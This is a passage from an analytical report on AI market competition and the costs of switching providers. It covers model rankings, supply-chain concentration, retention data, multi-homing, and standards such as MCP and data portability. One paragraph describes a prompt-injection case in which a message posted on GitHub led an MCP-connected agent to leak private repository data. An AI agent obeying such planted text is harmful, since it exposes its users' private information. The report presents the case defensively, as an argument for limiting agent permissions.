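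Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led for about a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. A laboratory can stay ahead longer by replacing one leading model with another, as OpenAI did for seven months in 2025 and for six months up to June 2026. Some changes of leader may also be noise. Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, each with a margin of error of about three points, and another Epoch dataset ranks them in the opposite order.

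Which laboratory leads also depends on the job. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, but described it as bad at software engineering. A customer with one specialised need could therefore have fewer good alternatives than the overall scores suggest.

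Many customers would not buy the top model, because a slightly weaker one at a far lower price can be worth more to them. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to earn its score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol does as well as GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place in September, at about 15 per cent of the cost. For most work at the end of 2026, at least three laboratories sell a usable model.

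### Models that customers cannot choose

These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only, citing the model's ability to hack into software. Two months later it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale but did not publicly release Claude Mythos 5, so independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5's safeguards refused some requests and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a handover on about 8 per cent of its tasks. Epoch's database also lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, as unreleased.

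There are good reasons to restrict a model that can break into other people's computers, but the restriction gives the laboratory a kind of power that competition between products on sale does not limit. If the laboratory gives one bank access and refuses another, the second bank cannot threaten to leave, because it was never a customer, and other laboratories may not offer anything equivalent. Having several laboratories does not help the bank if they all withhold the same ability for the same good reason.

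Laboratories can use unreleased models internally. This matters for the intelligence explosion argument because a model could speed up research without ever going on sale. A laboratory whose released model scores three points higher than a rival's could be much further ahead with its unreleased models, or could be behind if the rival has held back a stronger one.

A model can also become unavailable after its release. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first with 60 points but noted that it was unavailable. The best model anyone could use was Opus 4.8, with 56 points. Customers still had a good alternative, but it came from the same laboratory.

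### Shared chips, clouds and investors

Three laboratories with similar scores are not independent alternatives if they all depend on the same suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, Nvidia's share alone contributes 83², or 6,889 points, nearly four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Google is somewhat less dependent on Nvidia because it designs its own AI chips, but TSMC manufactures chips for both companies.

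The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A buyer elsewhere who switches laboratories will therefore often stay within the American government's reach.

Cloud companies own stakes in the laboratories as well as renting them chips. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in return for shares in the laboratories, some rights to revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The laboratories got discounted compute and promised to spend billions of dollars on their partners' clouds.

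According to the study, these terms could make it hard for a laboratory to leave its cloud company. Some contracts restricted work with other clouds, and moving a model to a different type of AI chip could take a long time. The cloud companies also received confidential information about their partners' models, customers and revenue, even though all three were developing their own AI models. One of them called this a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. The staff cautioned that the study was too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis, so it is better evidence of what the contracts contained than of any harm they did.

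The partnerships have since become less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts but kept a stake of about 27 per cent in the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon, and Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion with Microsoft. At the same time, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion.

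A laboratory with contracts at several cloud providers can more easily resist pressure from any one of them. Its customers may be no better off, because the same deals gave competing laboratories more suppliers and investors in common. If a business drops Google's Gemini in protest and moves to Claude, it pays Anthropic, which is partly owned by Google and buys cloud services from it. Google still loses money, but less than the business had been paying for Gemini.

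### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Rival models may also make the same mistakes, so switching may not help a customer who is leaving because of them. Shared mistakes hardly matter to a customer who is leaving over price.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one set and 60 per cent in the other, about double the baseline rates or more. Some of this agreement came from closely related models, such as two of Meta's Llama models that agreed on 97 per cent of their shared errors. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, so better alternatives may be less independent. The study also found correlated errors in models' ratings of CVs. If one employer's system underrates a job applicant, another employer's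 system could do the same, even with a different AI provider.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. This is closer to what a customer needs than the rate of agreement when both models are wrong, which leaves out the questions that only one model gets wrong and so does not show how often switching would help. If the share is 40 per cent, the customer would get the same mistake from either model in 40 of every 100 cases in which at least one model is wrong, and comparing the two answers would not reveal it.

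Forecasting gives a similar picture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Zero would mean that the errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. For n equally good forecasters whose errors have the same correlation r, the number of independent forecasters that would give an equally reliable average is

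n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

These three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (3/2.54). Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

A model's confidence does not reliably reveal the mistakes it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and three Claude models 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. The models were often highly consistent in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. These experiments used models that laboratories have since replaced, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

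Competing providers can also fail at the same time if they rely on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A business that paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both at once.

Small overlaps between providers make a backup much less reliable. If two providers are each out of service 1 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each provider's downtime instead comes from a network or data centre they share, both are down about 0.5 per cent of the time, or 44 hours a year.

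Even healthy competitors may not have enough spare capacity to serve all of a leading laboratory's customers. Suppose the leader handles 60 per cent of all AI use and then fails or cuts off its customers, while its competitors handle the other 40 per cent and could increase their output by a fifth. They could take on another 8 per cent of all use, which is less than a seventh of the displaced work. Any one customer could have switched on an ordinary day, but they cannot all switch at once unless somebody has paid for chips that normally stand idle.

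## What it costs people and businesses to change AI provider

A business that finds a good enough rival with enough spare chips to serve it still has to move its work there. It has to pay the new provider, rebuild whatever it built around the old model, and put up with mistakes until the new model works as well. Someone with a chatbot subscription might switch in an afternoon, while a bank might need a year.

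### What a customer has to rebuild

People who use a chatbot for themselves mainly stand to lose its memory of them when they switch. A chatbot that keeps old conversations can suggest a recipe without asking again about a nut allergy, but a new one has to be told. The loss grows with every month of use, and faster if the chatbot can also read the user's other accounts. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes Personal Intelligence, a feature Google began rolling out at the start of 2026 that connects the Gemini chatbot to a user's Gmail, photographs, YouTube and searches. Someone who leaves Gemini keeps the email account but loses a chatbot that can draw on it, unless the rival can connect to the same account. Some users also become attached to a particular model, as OpenAI found when it retired GPT-4o.

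A business that builds a model into its own software has more to replace. Its programmers write prompts, the instructions that the software sends with each request, and adjust them to the model's quirks until it gives the output they need. A prompt that gets only a table from one model may get a table and an introduction from another, and the introduction can crash a program written to read only the table.

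Careful businesses catch such problems by testing the new model on cases whose right answers they already know. These tests carry over to a new provider better than prompts do, because they describe what the business wants rather than how to get it from one model. Writing them costs money, but a business that has them can find out in a day whether a rival's model is good enough.

Some businesses also pay for *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on their own examples. The provider of a closed model keeps the fine-tuned version on its own computers, so a customer who leaves loses it. The customer still has the examples and can pay to train another model on them.

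*Agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using other software, may be the hardest to move to another provider. An agent often relies on its provider's tools for searching, running code and remembering earlier work, and it needs permission to use the customer's systems. Differences between models that are hardly noticeable on single questions also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 98 per cent of the time, while a rival that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time does so only about 82 per cent of the time.

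Other obstacles to switching have little to do with software. Staff have to learn what the new model does well and when to check its work. The business may have agreed to a minimum spend with its old provider in return for a discount. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, adds that a business has to consider security and administrative controls. A hospital's security staff, for example, need to know where a new provider would store patients' records and who could read them.

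| What the customer has to replace | Does the cost grow with use? | What an AI agent could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved history and memory | Yes, with every conversation | Summarise whatever the customer can export |
| Prompts | Yes, with every application | Rewrite most of them |
| Tests | Slightly, since old tests still work | Run them and draft new ones |
| Fine-tuned versions | Yes, with every version | Prepare the examples, but not pay for the training |
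| Agents and their tools | Yes, with every task and connection | Rewrite the connections, but not grant the permissions |
| Staff habits | Yes, with the number of staff | Very little |
| Contracts and security approval | Mostly no | Fill in the forms, but not end a contract early |

If F is the fixed cost of contracts and approval, and each of n applications costs a to move, the switching cost is

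S = F + an

If the fixed cost F is 60 and the cost per application a is 6, a business with one application pays 66 to move, while a business with 50 pays 360, or 7.2 per application. Heavy use alone therefore does not trap a customer, because the gain from a better deal also grows with use. A small business may find the fixed cost harder to bear.

The larger business loses this advantage if its applications pass work to each other, because moving one to a new provider means checking everything that depends on its output. Ten applications can have up to 45 connected pairs, and 50 can have up to 1,225. This problem is likely to grow for businesses whose agents hand tasks to other agents.

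Staying with a provider has costs too. When a provider retires a model, its customers have to adjust their prompts and rerun their tests even if they accept the replacement. If moving to a rival costs 120 and upgrading with the old provider costs 50, leaving at that point costs only 70 more than staying. Customers who want to leave should probably do it when they would have to upgrade anyway.

### Whether AI agents make moving cheaper

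AI agents are well suited to rewriting code for another company's API because the work is tedious, well defined and easy to test. They are also well suited to adjusting hundreds of prompts, since they can keep revising and testing them all night. Switching costs that consist mainly of programmers' time should therefore have fallen a lot.

How much an agent shortens the whole move depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a move takes ten weeks: five for code and prompts, two for testing, and three for contracts and security approval. An agent that cuts the code and prompt work to half a week reduces the total to five and a half weeks. If it also halves the testing, the move takes four and a half weeks, three of which the customer spends waiting for lawyers and security staff.

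An agent can run 1,000 test cases overnight, but someone at the business still has to decide whether a differently worded letter to a customer is better, worse or just different. An agent is also not much help in moving a chatbot's memory or a record of what the customer's agents have done if the old provider does not let customers export it.

Agents also give customers more to move. A business that once used AI to draft emails may now have agents that order stock, chase unpaid bills and update its accounts, each with its own permissions and saved notes. If agents designed those processes, perhaps no employee knows exactly how they work. Even if each application costs less to move, a business could easily pay as much in total, and might pay more.

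Competition can help here too, because a rival has a strong incentive to offer a good agent that moves customers over for free. But this would help least if one laboratory were far ahead, which is when customers would most need to be able to leave. If its lead were so large that only its agents could reliably rebuild a complicated system, customers would have to use those agents to move to a rival.

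So the claim is probably right for ordinary software and weakest for regulated businesses and for those that run many agents. The evidence on switching covers how often customers move, not what they spend on it. Records of what real moves cost before and after agents became capable would be useful.

### How often paying consumers leave

The best of that evidence comes from bank card records. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used American records covering 174 million people from January 2021 to April 2026, and identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. As Nordqvist explains, they kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the card was more likely to be that person's main one. This left 82 million people.

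In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services. OpenAI had 2.4 per cent and Anthropic 0.5 per cent, and nearly everyone who paid was on a plan costing $30 a month or less. Depending on the company, only 20 to 45 per cent of subscribers were still paying it a year later. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, gives more detail for first-time subscribers:

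| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

For comparison, Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70 per cent of subscribers for a year in the same records.

Most subscribers who leave do so early. OpenAI lost 23 per cent of new subscribers in the first month. The figures imply that it then lost about 8 per cent of the remainder a month until the third month, 5 per cent a month until the sixth, and 3 per cent a month after that. One explanation is that leaving gets harder as people build up history and habits. But the same pattern would appear if people who were only curious left quickly and everyone else's attachment stayed the same, and card records cannot show which explanation is right.

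Egan and colleagues also found that switching rises around the release of major models, and that fewer subscribers pay for several services at once than used to, although many still do. They take all three findings as signs that switching is easy and that consumers see little difference between the services. They also fitted an economic model to the records and found that people's taste for a particular company was weak compared with their taste for AI in general. Someone who values ChatGPT also tends to value Claude, but gets less out of the second service once they have the first.

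Consumers like that are hard to exploit. Faisal reports the economists' model-based estimate that a 10 per cent price rise would cut demand by 46 per cent. A company with 100 subscribers paying $20 a month takes in $2,000. If it raised the price to $22 and kept 54 of them, it would take in $1,188. Some of the 46 who left would return to a free plan or stop using AI instead of joining a rival, but the company would lose their money either way. That loss would matter to OpenAI, which got about 60 per cent of its revenue from consumer subscriptions at the start of 2026. Anthropic got roughly 20 per cent of its revenue from them, so its consumers have less leverage.

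### Why a bank found the opposite

The American bank PNC concluded from its customers' payments that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier". According to its *Consumer Health Check* (2026) for April, households with a subscription had been paying for an average of 6.7 consecutive months, up from 4.9 two years earlier. The February edition put the average at 7.5 months, so the level is uncertain, but both editions show an increase.

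The two findings are compatible because PNC counted how long households kept paying for AI from any provider. If a household pays for ChatGPT from January to June and for Claude from July to December, PNC counts 12 months of payments in a row, but on Egan and colleagues' measure OpenAI has lost a customer. If everyone kept paying for AI but changed company every six months, PNC's measure would show perfect retention, even though such a market would be close to ideal for anyone worried about a dominant provider.

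PNC's average can also rise when nobody's behaviour changes, because it covers only current subscribers. Suppose everyone subscribes for exactly three months, and 100 people joined two months ago, 200 last month and 400 this month. Current subscribers have then been paying for about 1.6 months on average, because most of them are new. If 100 people join every month instead, the average is 2.0 months. PNC reports that growth in the number of paying households has slowed from its peak, which would push the average up in the same way. To tell whether subscribers are staying longer, we would need figures for people who joined at the same time, like those in the table.

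CBS News, in *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, took PNC's finding as a sign that customers were satisfied, and PNC's economists thought that many were getting lasting value. But some customers may keep paying because they forget to cancel or find it too much trouble. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found that cancellations jump in months when a bank replaces someone's card and the person has to actively renew each subscription. They estimate that inattention and the trouble of cancelling roughly double what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers. They studied subscriptions in general, but there is no obvious reason why chatbot subscriptions would be different.

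Habit can also discourage switching. In *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits*, Webster (2026) expects people to settle on one AI service, much as they came to do most of their shopping in one place. The low retention figures are evidence against this for now, at least among paying users.

Card records leave out most users because they do not cover free plans or accounts that employers pay for, and they may miss subscriptions bought through an app store. Parks Associates' *AI Is Moving Beyond Free* reports that 22 per cent of consumers in American homes with internet access said in the second quarter of 2026 that they used a paid AI tool, more than seven times the share in the card records. Part of the gap is people whose employers pay, and survey respondents may also count more products as AI tools.

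Free users could be either more or less mobile than subscribers. They have no payment to cancel and can try a second service while keeping the first. A University of Maryland summary of the paper *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* describes app-store data on seven AI assistants from 2023 to 2025, in which big product launches tended to enlarge the whole market and took little from rival assistants. That looks different from the switching in the card records, perhaps because someone who pays $20 a month has a reason to choose one service. If many free users do keep several apps, they have a backup that paying customers increasingly lack.

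### Businesses that use several models

For businesses, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) draws on two sets of records. One came from OpenRouter, a model router popular with app developers. The other came from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, where the researchers could follow individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025.

Customers on OpenRouter switched providers quickly in 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point that year. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60 per cent of the work, and none of them had existed in February. But OpenRouter's customers switch unusually readily, since many are start-ups and the router saves them from connecting to each provider separately.

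Even there, many customers moved to a newer model from the same provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as fast as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Claude had qualities its customers could not get elsewhere. Customers may instead have stayed because their prompts worked well enough with the new Claude model and would have needed more changes for Gemini. Making switching easier would weaken the provider's hold on these customers only if the second explanation is right.

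Open-weight models allow a cleaner test, because several companies often run the same one. A customer who moves between them keeps the same model and has almost nothing to rewrite. Even so, the companies' prices for identical models vary widely. Demirer and colleagues estimate from day-to-day price changes that a company that charges 10 per cent more loses only about 10 per cent of its usage for that model. Differences in speed explain part of this, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices for its customers. Still, these findings suggest that many businesses leave an arrangement alone even when changing it would take little effort.

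In Azure's records, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent two years later. This rise overstates the move towards multi-homing, because most of the firms with several models put more than 90 per cent of their use on one of them, though a substantial number gave a second model at least 15 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think that most firms with several models were experimenting.

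Even this overstates how well protected a firm was against being cut off. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models often had two from OpenAI. It would lose both if OpenAI cut it off, and it depended on Microsoft for access to both. The records cover only requests that firms' software sent through an API, so they leave out chatbot accounts for staff. The volume of requests also doesn't show which ones came from an agent that would take months to rebuild.

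Azure has since begun to sell Anthropic's models too, as Amazon and Google do. A business that already has a contract with one of these cloud companies may now be able to switch models without finding a new supplier. This removes much of the fixed cost of switching but makes the business more dependent on the cloud company.

Most of the other evidence about businesses comes from surveys, and many of the organisations behind them have a stake in the results. Demirer and colleagues list recent surveys by Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures, which invest in AI companies, and by Kong, which sells software for managing traffic between programs. Surveys have advantages over the Azure records because they can cover every provider a company uses and can count *model families*, treating two versions of GPT as one.

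A survey that only counts model families doesn't show how much work each one handles. Suppose a company sends 94 per cent of its work to Claude and 3 per cent each to GPT and Gemini. It can truthfully report that it runs three model families, and if the survey includes trials, it can do so even if it doesn't rely on GPT or Gemini for anything. If Anthropic cut it off, it would have to move nearly all its work. Most large businesses could be running three or more families and still be almost as dependent on one provider as the firms on Azure were. A more useful survey would ask how much of its work a company could move within a week, and when it last tried to do so.

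### Why it helps to have used the alternative already

Using a second model for a small share of work might still help a lot in an emergency. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during routine maintenance disconnected Meta's data centres, taking Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, a dissertation by Valet (2026), includes a study with Dominik Rehse of how people responded.

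The two economists used records from people who let research companies track their phones and computers, 11,864 in the United States and 2,420 in Spain. They estimated how many minutes went to something else for each minute of Meta use that a person lost. If someone lost 20 minutes of Meta use and spent 10 more minutes on YouTube, the substitution rate to YouTube was 0.5.

When Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unavailable, people who already used other companies' services replaced the lost time with alternatives at about ten times the rate of people who used only Meta's. Both groups could download rival apps for free, but the Meta-only users hardly switched. In a hypothetical example with rates of 0.3 and 0.03, someone who lost an hour on Meta's services would have spent 18 minutes on an alternative in the first group and less than two minutes in the second.

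Switching to another service during the outage cost no money, so something else must have held people back. One reason was surely that they expected Facebook to return. They also had to think of an alternative, install it, make an account and find their friends. People used substitutes more in the second half of the outage than in the first, which suggests that they needed time to adjust. Many put their devices down instead. In the United States, total time on devices fell by more than the time lost on Meta's services.

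In the four weeks after the outage, the heaviest users of Meta's services reduced Meta's share of their time more than light users did, and the difference grew each week. In the United States, most of the time diverted from Meta went to TikTok and Snapchat. Valet suggests that an interruption can teach people about alternatives they had ignored. If so, a dominant provider that cuts customers off even briefly risks some of them learning that they can manage without it.

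The tenfold difference doesn't prove that a second account makes people more mobile. Those who already had several services may have been more adventurous or better with technology, and might have coped well anyway. Giving everyone else an account on a rival service might achieve much less. Finding out would take an experiment, such as one that gave some chatbot users a free subscription to a rival and then interrupted their usual service.

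Switching chatbots is easier than switching social networks because users don't need their friends to move with them. During an outage, someone with an urgent question also has more reason to look for an alternative than someone who was passing the time on Instagram. Switching is much harder for a business with agents inside its accounts, since it cannot replace them by downloading another app.

With those reservations, the study makes the decline in multi-homing look less reassuring. Egan and colleagues reasonably take the decline as a sign of competition, because people pay for one service when any of several will do. But a customer with one subscription also has one account, one set of saved conversations and one set of habits. Consumers may be becoming less prepared to switch quickly, even as they grow more willing to switch under ordinary circumstances. Lisa quotes Jonathan Gropper,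 who runs a non-profit organisation that tracks AI systems, comparing advanced users to mechanics with several screwdrivers. The card records suggest that fewer subscribers now pay for more than one service.

Businesses can pay some of the switching cost in advance. A firm that sends a tenth of each kind of work to a second provider has already signed the contract, passed the security checks and learned which prompts fail. Suppose this costs 3 a month and reduces the cost of a full move from 120 to 24. Spread over a year, the cost of moving falls from 10 a month to 2, so the most the main provider can take before the firm leaves also falls by 8 a month. The arrangement could pay for itself even if the firm never moves, as long as the main provider knows about it. A firm that gives its second model only one easy task, as many of the firms on Azure may have been doing, gets much less for its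 money.

### When one provider is clearly ahead

All of these figures describe what customers did while competing models were similar in quality. The card records end in April 2026, before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, and the Azure records end in June 2025. Egan and colleagues expect competition to hold prices down only if the companies' models remain similar in quality, and they point out that a company could gain market power if its rivals cannot match the quality of its models.

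In that case, low switching costs could make things worse, because customers can leave the followers as easily as they can leave the leader. Suppose two laboratories each have 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, so each takes in $1 billion a month. One releases a much better model, and 60 per cent of the other's subscribers move to it. The leader now takes in $1.6 billion and the follower $400 million, which leaves the follower far less to spend on the chips it needs to catch up. If its subscribers had found it harder to leave, the follower would have kept more of its income, and the leader's customers would have had a stronger rival to turn to later.

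This result complicates the case for protecting people by making it easier to switch, because easy switching does not by itself keep rival providers in business. Lock-in can still harm customers, since a leader can immediately exploit the customers it has locked in, and new rivals struggle to get started.

Laboratories that fell behind would keep some customers, since many do not need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that the models people used for translation on OpenRouter averaged 0.32, and those they used for programming averaged 0.51, on a scale where the strongest models scored above 0.7 in late 2025. A laboratory that fell behind in programming could therefore still sell its models for translation.

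Yet one company can dominate even undemanding work. Translation on OpenRouter scored close to 8,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index in 2025, roughly the score a market would have if one company did 89 per cent of the work and another did the rest. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. All four scores are well above OpenRouter's overall score, because different companies lead in different kinds of work.

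Such leads did not always last. Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Anthropic's models for most of 2025, until xAI overtook Anthropic after releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap model, in late August.

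## Interoperability and the right to take data elsewhere

Some of the difficulty of changing AI providers comes from choices that companies could make differently or regulators could overrule. Customers have less code to rewrite if the new provider's models accept requests in the same format as the old one's. People also have less to lose by leaving a chatbot if they can export what it remembers about them. Regulators have imposed rules that make switching easier on phone companies and banks, and the European Union has begun to apply such rules to AI.

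### Moving a customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop in Ireland has an AI agent that answers customers' questions, traces parcels and pays refunds of up to €100, using a model from provider A. The agent works with 12 of the shop's systems, such as the order database and the payment service, and keeps notes on every open case. The shop wants to move the agent to provider B. The table gives invented figures for the days of staff time this might take, first if the providers have nothing in common and then if they follow shared standards.

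| Step | Nothing shared | Shared standards | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests to provider B | 5 | 1 | Compatible API |
| Reconnect 12 systems | 24 | 4 | Model Context Protocol |
| Move the notes on open cases | 8 | 3 | Export in a common format |
| Rewrite the agent's instructions | 15 | 15 | Nothing |
| Test it on past conversations | 12 | 12 | Nothing |
| Agree a contract and pass security checks | 16 | 16 | Nothing, unless the shop uses a router |
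| Total | 80 | 51 | |

An API defines how a program sends text to a model, lists the tools the model may use and receives the answer. Many programmers learned OpenAI's format first, so Google, Anthropic and most companies that run open-weight models built interfaces that accept it. A business using a compatible API can switch to another provider by changing a web address, an access key and the model's name, but it loses any features the shared format doesn't support. Anthropic's version, for instance, launched without Anthropic's discount for instructions a customer sends repeatedly, and Anthropic recommended it mainly for testing.

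A company that controls a format can also change it to suit itself. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a newer interface that can store a conversation on OpenAI's computers and run OpenAI's search tools. Rivals can copy the format, but a customer who relies on the stored conversations and search tools has more to replace when switching providers.

How easily the shop can switch also depends on how it built its software. If the software calls the model from 40 places, programmers have to find and change all 40, whereas a firm that sends every call through one point only changes a setting. Vonk (2026) makes this comparison in *Dependency only becomes lock-in when you cannot switch* and warns that people who say they can switch in a day "usually mean the call works within a day". Even if the call works, provider B's model might pay a refund where provider A's would first have asked for a photograph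 of the broken chair, and the shop will find that out only by testing.

### Connecting tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to use other software. A shop using MCP writes a small program, called a server, for each of its systems. The server lists the actions available to the AI application, such as looking up an order, and the information each one needs. The model chooses an action, the application sends the request to the server, and the server returns the result.

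Any application that supports the protocol can use the same servers. If m AI applications each work with n systems, they need about m + n pieces of software with the protocol, instead of m × n separate connections without it. For two providers and 12 systems, the total is 14 instead of 24, and adding the second provider takes one new piece of software instead of 12. The shop still has to grant permissions and check that the new model chooses tools sensibly, so the table lists four days for this step.

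OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic transferred it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software. The transfer makes it harder for Anthropic to shape the standard in its own favour, although companies that pay many engineers to work on a standard usually have a lot of influence over it.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, now also at the Linux Foundation, lets agents communicate with each other. The shop's agent might use it to send a courier's agent a query about a lost wardrobe. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, and the two exchange requests and results without access to each other's memory, tools or model. The courier therefore doesn't need to change anything when the shop moves to provider B. But the protocol doesn't help the shop get its notes out of the old agent, because it keeps each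 agent's contents hidden.

Open connections also give attackers more opportunities. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that someone could post a message in a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trick an agent connected through MCP into leaking information from the owner's private projects. The agent treated the message as an instruction. A closed interface that gave an agent the same access would have the same weakness, so the attack is a better argument for limiting what each agent may do, as the shop does with its €100 cap on refunds, than for keeping interfaces closed.

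### Taking a chatbot's memory along

ChatGPT and Claude both let people download their conversations, but a file with three years of chats is awkward to move to a rival. It is quicker to ask the old chatbot for a summary of everything in its memory and paste that into the new one, a method Anthropic has supported since 2025. This will probably transfer facts such as a nut allergy, but not the old chatbot's access to email or any details the summary misses. The quality of the summary also depends on a model run by the company the customer is leaving.

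Europeans have had a legal right to some of this data since May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Article 20 lets people obtain, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have "provided" to a company and pass it to another company. Guidance from European regulators interprets "provided" to include data that a service observes about its users, but not what it infers from that data. A user's messages to a chatbot clearly qualify, but a personality profile that the chatbot has written from them may not.

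The right also belongs only to individuals, so the furniture shop cannot use it to recover its agent's notes, and the new provider does not have to accept the file. Letting people take everything at once also creates a security risk, since anyone who gets into the account can download years of conversations about illnesses, debts and other people's secrets. Companies therefore have to check who is asking, but a check that is too strict makes leaving harder.

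### Routers and the sale of OpenRouter

A model router could save the furniture shop more time. If the shop already buys through a router that offers provider B's model, it may not need a new contract, and its security staff have less to check. If this cuts the last step in the table from 16 days to 6, the whole move takes 41 days, about half the original 80.

OpenRouter, the leading router, gives customers access to more than 400 models from over 80 providers. It can send each request to the cheapest or fastest provider, and customers can choose a fallback model for emergencies (Demirer et al.). It charges 5.5 per cent on credit purchases, or 5 per cent of the usual price if customers use their own account with an AI lab. A company that spends $10,000 a month on AI would pay OpenRouter roughly $500.

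On 19 August 2026 the payments company Stripe announced that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. Neither company disclosed the price, but SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) compares press reports, which range from just over $7 billion to more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May. Its annualised revenue in March was about $50 million, which at a 5 per cent fee implies around $1 billion a year of spending on models. A price of $7.5 billion would be about 150 times that revenue. Either Stripe expects extraordinary growth or it thinks OpenRouter's position between customers and laboratories is worth much more than the fees.

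Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* takes the second view. A router influences which providers get work, and Stripe already handles payments for companies that sell AI, so owning OpenRouter would involve it in both the buying and the selling of AI. Stripe could also learn which models each customer uses, for what and at what cost. OpenRouter (2026) says its commitment to treat models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company", and promises to route requests in the user's best interest.

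Customers have some protection if that promise fails. OpenRouter's interface follows OpenAI's format, so a firm that has kept its own accounts with two laboratories can bypass the router by changing a few settings. OpenRouter also has competitors. Ramp, a spending-management company, launched a router on the same day as Stripe's announcement. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, expects Stripe to care more about customer relationships than about the margin on each request, which would make high fees less likely.

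Small laboratories and hosting companies may be at greater risk than customers. If a new laboratory finds most of its customers through OpenRouter, a lower place in the rankings or lower priority in automatic model selection could ruin it, and customers might never notice that they had lost an alternative. Stripe does not make models, so it has less reason to favour one than Google or Microsoft would. But conflicts of interest existed before the sale, since OpenRouter's investors included a venture arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026).

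Large customers can run their own router. The University of New South Wales, which has bought ChatGPT for more than 80,000 students and staff, is also developing a system that gives them a choice of models. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, argues that universities should control such systems themselves, with common rules for privacy and access, and treat the models as replaceable. Education ministers meeting at UNESCO in September 2026 called for portable data and interoperable systems. Vonk thinks a single team can often just send all its requests through one simple program.

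### What the cloud rules cover

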